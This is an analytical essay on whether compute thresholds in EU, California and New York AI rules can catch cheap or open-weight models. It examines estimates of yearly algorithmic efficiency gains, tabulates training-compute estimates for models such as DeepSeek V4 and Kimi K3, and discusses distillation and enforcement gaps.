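Thomas Thurston made a more serious attempt while working at Intel's investment arm. He took 48 business plans that Intel had funded and used Christensen's ideas to predict which ventures had survived. He predicted that a venture would succeed if it improved on existing products in a market where Intel was established, or if it was disruptive and had its own unit. He was right more than 85 percent of the time, according to Xconomy's *How to Predict Whether a Startup Will Succeed or Fail* (2010). He then spent a year with Christensen extending the test to about 100 Intel ventures and hundreds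 of outside companies, and again reached 85 percent accuracy.

Thurston's overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only about 10 percent of the 48 ventures survived. Someone who predicted failure for every venture would have been right about 90 percent of the time. Thurston may still have shown skill if he picked out most of the few survivors, but his overall accuracy doesn't show whether he did.

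Thurston also had a stake in the result, since he went on to use the model in his consulting business. Classifying companies as disruptive or sustaining takes judgement. He counts Amazon as disruptive because customers had to wait for their books, even though it offered far more titles than any shop. He was predicting whether ventures would survive, which is very different from predicting whether they would displace a market leader.

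In *Disruption theory as a predictor of innovation success/failure*, Raynor (2011) used the same 48 ventures to test whether other people could learn the method. Business students judged six disguised plans, had a short lesson in disruption theory, and then judged six more. After the lesson they were up to 50 percent more accurate, but at most 15 percent of the ventures they picked had survived. The lesson seems to have helped, though practice on the first six plans may account for some of the gain.

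### What carries over to AI oversight

All the studies of past disruptions count companies or technologies that lost their lead. None of them measured how often an inferior product reached some fixed level of usefulness. That gap matters here because a cheap model can become dangerous while still far behind the leader, as in the earlier fixed-bar example.

LED lighting shows that a technology can be good enough for some uses before it overtakes the leader. A company new to the lighting market introduced LEDs in 1971, and they gave less light per watt than the leading lamps. They still hadn't overtaken the leader by 2000, when Sood and Tellis's lighting data end, so they count as not disruptive. LEDs have since become the standard choice for light bulbs, but even in 2000 they were good enough for anyone who needed only a small light.

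For the same reason, the cases in which old and new products coexisted should not reassure people overseeing AI. Mail-order catalogues did not ruin department stores, but many people bought from them. Similarly, a criminal can still download an open-weight model that has one percent of the market.

The tests count more against the idea that regulators will overlook cheap models because leading companies overlooked cheap products. King concludes that established companies "will seldom ignore new entrants", even when the newcomer looks like a textbook disruptor. If companies mostly paid attention to entrants they had a financial reason to ignore, the analogy gives little reason to expect regulators to do worse. Cannibalisation, the best-measured cause of delay among companies, doesn't apply to regulators.

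The theory may apply to the developers, though. A company that earns its money from an expensive closed model has a reason to hold back a cheap substitute, so cheap models are more likely to come from companies with less revenue at risk. Frontier rules probably cover those companies least.

Some regulators are more like the leaders that couldn't respond. American airlines before 1978 could see that a cheaper rival would take their passengers, but the law limited what they could do about it. Similarly, California's officials may notice a worrying model below their threshold, but they have no power to designate it.

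The rush of newcomers that King and Baatartogtokh describe also applies to AI. Suppose that each of five frontier companies has a 10 percent chance this year of finding some new way to make models dangerous, and that each of 100 developers of cheaper models has a 1 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one developer finds such a way is 41 percent for the frontier group and 63 percent for the cheaper group. An overseer could therefore be wrong to ignore the developers of cheaper models as a group, even if each one is unlikely to produce a surprise.

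The history of technology is little help in predicting when cheap models will improve. Sood and Tellis found that most technologies improved in bursts, with long periods of no progress between them. One kind of lamp didn't improve for almost 20 years and then regained the lead. If cheap models stopped improving at some dangerous task for a year, an overseer couldn't safely conclude that they had reached their limit.

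King and Baatartogtokh call disruption theory "a warning rather than a prediction". The usefulness of a warning depends on the cost of acting on it if it is false, which can be high for a company. King's example is Kodak, which worked with Christensen on its plan for digital photography, became the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, and went bankrupt anyway. Its rival Fujifilm prospered by putting its knowledge of chemicals to other uses. A regulator who acts on a false warning about a cheap model pays only for some tests. Five correct warnings out of 13 would therefore be a decent reason to test 13 models, even though they would be a poor basis for risking a company. They wouldn't justify imposing the full frontier duties on every developer of cheap models, and they don't show when a dangerous cheap model will arrive, which depends largely on how quickly the cost of training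 one falls.

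## How fast a given capability becomes cheaper to train

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with C0 operations, and that a rule applies to models trained with more than T. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it has fallen to

C0 / g^t

The capability drops below the threshold when this equals T, which happens at

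t = ln(C0 / T) / ln(g)

If a capability first appears at 10^27 FLOP and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could reproduce it below the 10^26 threshold of California and New York after 2.1 years, and below the EU's 10^25 threshold after 4.2 years. If the compute falls by a factor of 60 each year, the times are 0.6 and 1.1 years. Researchers have published estimates at both ends of this range. A legislature that takes two years to amend a law could barely keep up at the lower rate and could not keep up at the higher one.

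This formula resembles the earlier one for how far a follower trails the leader, but there g was the fall in dollar cost, which includes cheaper chips. Legal thresholds count operations, so here g reflects only better methods and data. Because the time depends on the ratio of C0 to T, lowering a threshold tenfold always adds the same delay for a given g, 2.1 years if g is 3 and about seven months if g is 60.

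The formula estimates when somebody could train such a model, though possibly nobody will. A careful later developer could also get under the threshold sooner than the formula predicts, because the first developer to reach a capability is usually in a hurry and may use far more compute than the task requires.

### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

The usual baseline comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares this with two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold gain that researchers inferred from the prices of open models. These figures give the baseline only limited support, because Amodei's is a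 guess and the price study concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has since criticized such estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he describes two ways of making them. One is to pick a test score, find models that reached it with successively less compute, and fit a trend line. Few models qualify, so the results are noisy, and some imply an implausible 30,000-fold improvement a year. The other is to fit one equation relating compute, date and capability to all models at once. This uses more data but depends on the equation being right. Ho acknowledges that one of his papers assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

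The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and kept those that had reached a given score on a combined index of tests with less training compute than any earlier model. For each score level, he fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The average across levels, weighted by his own judgement, was a 60-fold gain a year, but the median was only 16-fold. In the discussion under the full version on LessWrong, he prefers the median because a few odd models affect it less. He accepts that leaving out closed models with unknown compute is a weakness, though he expects it to make his estimates too low. For the following year he predicted a 20-fold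 gain, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

So the top of the range is its weakest part, but it is still cited. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, gives the span of current estimates as 3 to 60.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 baseline covers only pre-training, whereas Scher's figures include gains from later training, which has become much more important since reasoning models appeared. Scher's method also follows the record-holder at each date, while a single equation describes something closer to the average developer. Following the record-holder is the right way to find when a capability can first be trained below a threshold, because only one developer needs to do it. But record-holders may have tuned their models to the tests or trained them on the outputs of stronger models.

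At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed. This isolates the effect of algorithms, but developers also change their data, so the figure is too low for predicting when a capability crosses a threshold.

Ho's best guess, covering all training compute, is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that he might give a different answer on another day.

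| Estimate | Yearly gain | From 10^27 to below 10^26 | From 10^27 to below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| Ho and co-authors, pre-training | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A tenfold gain a year seems the most reasonable single figure for current models, mainly because it includes later training without relying on a few extreme cases. A simpler comparison from Epoch AI suggests a smaller gain, two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard exam.

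### The "Secret Sauce" study

Leading developers might do well because they have methods that others lack, or simply because they use more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated the training compute of each as 6ND, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They then fitted an equation to all 809:

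logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)), which accounts for extra points being harder to gain near the top of the scale. The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", captures what one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder captures what is specific to one model.

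The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.69. Dividing it by 0.79 converts it to compute, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score. The middles of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the rate roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 baseline. That rate is shaky to extrapolate, because the effect for the months in between is just as large, which places all of the shared progress before mid-2024.

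Differences between developers are much larger than the shared gain. The most efficient companies got up to 61 times as much from each operation as small developers did. Microsoft got about 60 times as much, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, despite its reputation for low-cost training. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to tell whether either had an advantage. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjustment for compute and release period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

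This matters for the crossing time, because the developer who reproduces a capability need not be as wasteful as the one who discovered it. If the follower is s times as efficient as the pioneer was at the start, then

t = ln(C0 / (s × T)) / ln(g)

With C0 at ten times the threshold, a follower who is ten times as efficient could get under it at once, whatever g is.

The most striking drop is at a modest level of capability, a score of 15 percent after correcting for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer had used to reach that score fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. The data span slightly more than two years, so these are gains of about 6-fold and nearly 60-fold a year. Much of the dispute over g therefore appears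 within this one study, where the estimate depends on whether to count the models trained with the least compute by any developer, large or small.

A score of 15 percent is far below any dangerous level of capability. The best model in the first year, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent at the end of the period. The paper doesn't show the detailed results behind the 8,000-fold figure, and some of the efficient models learned from larger "teacher" models whose compute isn't counted.

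At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and on the logit scale this growth alone accounts for more than the whole improvement in the score. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates for the compute of closed models such as GPT-4.5, but compute remained the main driver when they left those models out.

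People who want to watch the frontier first can cite this study because new heights of performance have required enormous training runs, so a compute threshold should catch a capability when it first appears. People who expect danger from models below the frontier can cite it too, because efficiency gains have mostly reduced the compute needed for capabilities that were no longer new. In the formula, compute at the frontier determines C0, and efficiency below it determines g. A threshold can therefore be very good at catching the first dangerous model but bad at catching later ones that need less compute.

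The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The field has since moved heavily towards reasoning models, so the 80 to 90 percent figure may already be out of date.

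### Whether gains at large scale help smaller training runs

So far we have assumed that g is the same for training runs of every size. But some methods save the same fraction of compute on any run, while others save a larger fraction on larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a sparse model that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Someone training at the smaller scale would gain little from using it.

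*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, describes experiments that trained small models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations helped a little at every size, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels. One was a better rule for dividing compute between a model's parameters and its training data. The other was the move from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

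The later conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of 6,930-fold for the largest models and concludes that progress for small models "has been far slower than previously assumed". However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the large totals come from extending the trend to 10^23. Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation. The criticism is fair, because the rate at which a gain grows with scale may change at larger scales.

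The same pattern may appear in the data on real models. Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation separately to the major developers' larger and smaller models. Their coefficients imply a shared gain of about 50-fold for the larger models and only 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. Each group has just 61 models and the uncertainties are wide, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Gains made at 10^27 FLOP probably carry over to runs just under the legal thresholds. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but it is millions of times larger than the runs in these experiments, so methods that help at large scale should mostly help there too. Someone training a model from scratch with 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP would miss many of the gains. The compute needed to train a capability may therefore fall below 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP fairly quickly, but take much longer to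 come within a hobbyist's budget. This delay somewhat reduces the concern about lone amateurs, but the thresholds could still miss the capability soon after it first appears.

Better data may be an exception. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvement in data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while improvement in designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Developers with little money can therefore benefit from these gains, and anyone can download the data sets.

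Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 44-fold, or just under 1.9-fold a year. That is well below most of the estimates in the table. The test covered only pre-training with public recipes. If the faster estimates are right, most of the difference must come from scale, private methods, later training or learning from stronger models.

### How much compute it takes to invent a better method

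A government might hope to slow g itself by limiting the compute that researchers can use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how well this would have worked. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

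The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, one 250,000th of the EU's upper threshold, and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett found that even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100.

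His totals omit failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. They also exclude anything that closed laboratories did not disclose. But researchers under a cap would have used less compute. The median compute behind an innovation, excluding innovations that need almost none, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, still only a tenth of the EU's upper threshold.

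The Transformer was cheap to invent and most valuable to those with the most compute. If that is typical, a small laboratory can discover a method that mainly helps large ones, and pausing the largest training runs would not stop such discoveries. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some of the research itself. He rates the loss of control through continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because published methods remain known.

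### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

Most of these estimates rest on data that end in 2025. Frontier companies rarely publish the data needed to update them, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released part of the company's internal record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's successive models, after pre-training and before any later training, predicted code from the company's own software that they had not trained on.

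The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. It is computed by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37 percent, for the correct token, and 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

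METR, which evaluates frontier models, analysed the 13 published scores. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The record doesn't show that g has risen sharply, because it gives each model's date but not its training compute. A fall in loss could come from better methods or from a bigger run. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would also help in estimating g. One commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump is mostly a delayed catch-up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to several larger runs in quick succession. This fits the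 observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Pretraining loss also misses gains from later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models with equal loss still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. An estimate of g based on pretraining alone would miss this improvement.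 Some of it does require more compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too, and California's law counts that compute.

There is less evidence that g itself is rising. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains, more than extra compute, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic's progress, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing more of the research.

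If the pace of efficiency gains has also doubled, two years of gains would arrive in one, so g would be squared and every crossing time would halve. A g of 3 would become 9, and the compute needed to train a capability that first appeared at 10^27 FLOP would fall below 10^26 in about one year instead of two. A g of 10 would become 100, and the same fall would take six months, half the time between California officials' annual reviews of their definitions.

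## Which cheap models fall below the thresholds, and why

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in early 2025, yet its training took less than half the compute that would have put it in the EU's upper class. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has the same sparse design. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), only 37 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives

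6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Reinforcement learning added fairly little to the pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that for R1-Zero, an experimental counterpart to R1, it used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, bringing the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This additional training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent.

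Lowering the thresholds would not fix two problems that can make the rules fail even for models above them. Regulators may have little power over a model's developer, and the duties may make little sense once the weights are public.

### Estimates for the current models

The table applies 6ND to ten low-cost or open-weight models. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the active parameters and training tokens for both V4 models. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives them for K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The newsletter *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* gives the figures for Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines.

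The estimates marked "rough" assume between 15 and 45 trillion tokens, the range across the other six models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters for K3, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives 55 billion for Ergo. The active parameter count for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is also a guess. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, had 754 billion parameters in total, according to The Decoder, and the other sparse models here use 3 to 5.5 percent of their parameters at a time. If GLM-5.3 is similar in size and uses a similar share, it has 23 to 42 billion active parameters.

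| Model | Country | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Position | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds | Basic |
| Kimi K2 | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below both | Basic |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below both | Basic |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | China | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below both | Basic |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3 percent below 10^25 | Depends on later training |
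| GLM-5.3 | China | 0.2 to 1.1 × 10^25 (rough) | Probably below both | Probably basic |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^25 (rough) | Near 10^25 | Unclear |
| Inkling | US | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 | Systemic-risk |
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.9 to 2.8 × 10^25 (rough) | Very probably above 10^25 | Systemic-risk |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Similar to K3 or higher (rough) | Very probably above 10^25 | Systemic-risk |

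"Basic" means the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, and "systemic-risk" adds the duties for models in the upper class. If the estimates are right, California and New York impose no frontier duties on any of these models.

K3 would have crossed 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already used nearly that many for K2 and about twice as many for K2.5, so it probably used at least that many for K3, its new flagship. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3.1 Pro in the same size class, and if Moonshot built it by training K3 further, its cumulative training compute is higher than K3's. Ergo could be on either side of 10^25, because it would have crossed at 30 trillion tokens, in the middle of the assumed range.

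K3 is also the most expensive of the Chinese models. Fortune (2026) lists it at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 being above the EU's threshold is therefore little reassurance to an overseer who worries mainly about low-priced models.

### Models below the number

Such big models stay under 10^25 FLOP largely because they are sparse. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any token. If all of them had been active over the same 33 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass even the American states' threshold. Developers use sparse designs because they make models cheaper to train and run, not to avoid regulation.

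V4-Pro is so close to the EU's threshold that its legal class depends on how much of its later training is counted. About one trillion more tokens would put it over. According to 1011-a's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek used roughly 946 billion extra tokens to turn V3 into V3.2, and the same amount would leave V4-Pro just under the threshold, at 9.98 × 10^24. If reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be over it, at about 1.16 × 10^25. DeepSeek had time to train the model further between the preview in April 2026 and the final version, which SemiAnalysis dates to 13 August.

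V4-Pro is probably over the threshold once all its compute is counted, but a regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to confirm this, because the 6ND estimate can easily be off by more than 3 percent. If V4-Pro is below the threshold, DeepSeek could be exempt even from the documentation duties, because it released the V4 previews under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence.

GLM-5.3 is the more worrying case. It is the strongest open-weight model at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It would reach 10^25 FLOP only if its active parameters and training tokens were both near the top of their assumed ranges. Z.ai's earlier spending also suggests modest training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 12.3 percent of the $216 million Z.ai spent on research compute over a year ending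 in mid-2025. Under the paper's mid-range assumptions about chip efficiency and rental prices, that money would buy about 10^25 FLOP in total for all the models Z.ai released in roughly that period. Z.ai has since raised money by listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so GLM-5.3 may have had a much larger budget.

It is much clearer that K3 and Ergo fall below the states' threshold of 10^26. To reach it through pre-training alone, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens and Ergo about 300 trillion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports an estimate that all the text in the world also comes to around 300 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning, which California counts, could make up part of the shortfall, but K3 would probably need several times as much compute for it as for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to pass the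 threshold, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 would have done so by the start of 2027.

### Models above the number but beyond easy reach

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so Moonshot has systemic-risk duties there for K3 if the estimate above is right. Enforcing those duties is harder. The Commission can ask Moonshot for documents and corrective measures, but the company has little to lose by refusing if it has few assets or staff in Europe.

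The short gap between announcement and release makes this worse. Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the full weights by 27 July. The Commission would have had 11 days to act before anyone in Europe could download the model from a foreign website. After that, even a cooperative developer couldn't withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

American regulators have no more power over Moonshot. The federal testing framework is voluntary, and California's threshold is too high to cover it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which could limit what a Chinese company trains. But Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

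A government can sometimes learn about a model without legal power over its developer. The British and American testing institutes examined K3 together and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. A developer beyond a government's easy reach may also act on the risk itself. Moonshot said that it cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). It released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so a determined user could put back some of what Moonshot took out.

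### Models above the number with public weights

Inkling is about 10 percent over the EU's threshold, and its developer, Thinking Machines, is American, so neither the threshold nor the developer's location explains a gap here. The open-source exemption doesn't explain one either, because it doesn't cover models in the upper class. But some of the duties depend on the developer still controlling its model. A company that has published its weights has no reason to guard them against theft. It also can't see what people do with their own copies, so it will hear about many serious incidents late or never.

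The EU's one-third rule for people who modify a model leaves another gap. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a third of its training compute is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what Kimi K2's pre-training used. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a commercial service that lets customers retrain the whole model. A customer could make K3 much better at a dangerous task while using far less compute than the one-third threshold.

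Amazon published Ergo's weights under its own licence rather than a standard open-source one, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. If that licence doesn't meet the EU's definition of open source, Amazon must supply technical documentation that DeepSeek may be able to skip, even though people can download both companies' models.

In California and New York, cheap models fall outside the rules mainly because the threshold is so high. A threshold of 10^25 would cover Inkling and K3, though the states would still have to enforce their rules against a company in China. The EU's threshold already covers the largest open-weight models but probably not GLM-5.3, which matters more for hacking than several models above the threshold.

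### Compute that the total leaves out

All these estimates treat a model as the product of one training run. That was reasonable when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways, and the rules count only some of these.

Distillation causes the largest discrepancy. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 300 billion active parameters processes the same text so that the student can imitate its predictions. Running the teacher takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6. (The models are invented.)

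| What the regulator counts | Total | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU's inclusion of synthetic data could justify the middle row, at least when the teacher writes text for the student. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text took about 25 percent of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

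Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's output would do little to catch a company that trains its model on a rival chatbot's answers. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 5,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters (both guesses), producing them took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the EU's threshold. MiniMax benefited from Claude's training, which took far more compute. But if a regulator added all of that training to the student's total, every model that learned from Claude would exceed the threshold, including small hobby projects. It would also be hard to decide which teachers' training to count, because ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI output.

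Later training is easier to count, but each operation can add much more ability than one in pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a hard science exam and o1 scored 77 percent, though o1's extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the original compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight in the total, but Epoch AI says researchers understand the separate contributions poorly, so any weight would be close to a guess.

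Compute used to answer questions is harder to account for, because the user decides how much to use after the developer has finished, so no total calculated before release can include it. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute, but DeepSeek reports that it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, though it still trails on the most complex work. A tester can allow for this by measuring capability directly, giving the model a generous thinking budget and good tools.

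Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organisations, which would avoid arguments about what belongs to a particular model. This would work well for frontier companies. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI spent only 9.6 percent of its 2024 research compute budget on the final training runs of released models, so counting only those runs misses most of its research compute. But a threshold based on total research spending would probably widen the gap for cheap models. OpenAI spent $5 billion, compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax. A threshold that included Z.ai would have to be less than a twentieth of OpenAI's budget.

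The most practical accounting change is probably to have developers report pre-training, later training, synthetic data, and any teacher models separately. Regulators could then notice a model with a small compute total but a very capable teacher, a combination that a single number would not capture.

### Whether cheap entrants depend on the frontier

The disk drive entrants Christensen studied could have kept improving even if the leading firms had closed. But if developers of cheap AI models rely on copying frontier models, they are followers, and frontier companies could slow them down by guarding their own models' outputs.

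Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder thinks K3's test results fit the accusation, because the model does much better on general tasks than on hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill.

This is plausible but weak evidence. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 also did poorly on research-level mathematics, which Anthropic has no obvious reason to block. A company that concentrated on popular coding and office tasks would produce the same pattern without copying anyone. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, too late to affect much beyond the last stages of training, although Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier.

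scaling01 does attribute some of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation, but can't tell how much. They have improved faster than American ones on one popular index since around autumn 2025. Catching up may simply be easier when someone else has already found what works, and the skills on that index are easy to train for.

Denain and Wu looked at spending for signs that follower companies rely on the work of leading developers. A follower that can skip failed experiments should put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent, more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12 percent when the company's video models are excluded. Z.ai's share was also about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies.

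The Chinese developers do their own research. DeepSeek redesigned how V4 handles long texts, and at a million tokens of context V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as V3.2. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, says that a shortage of chips "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." Interconnects' *Kimi K3* adds that Chinese laboratories can put more of their limited compute into training because demand for AI services took off later in China.

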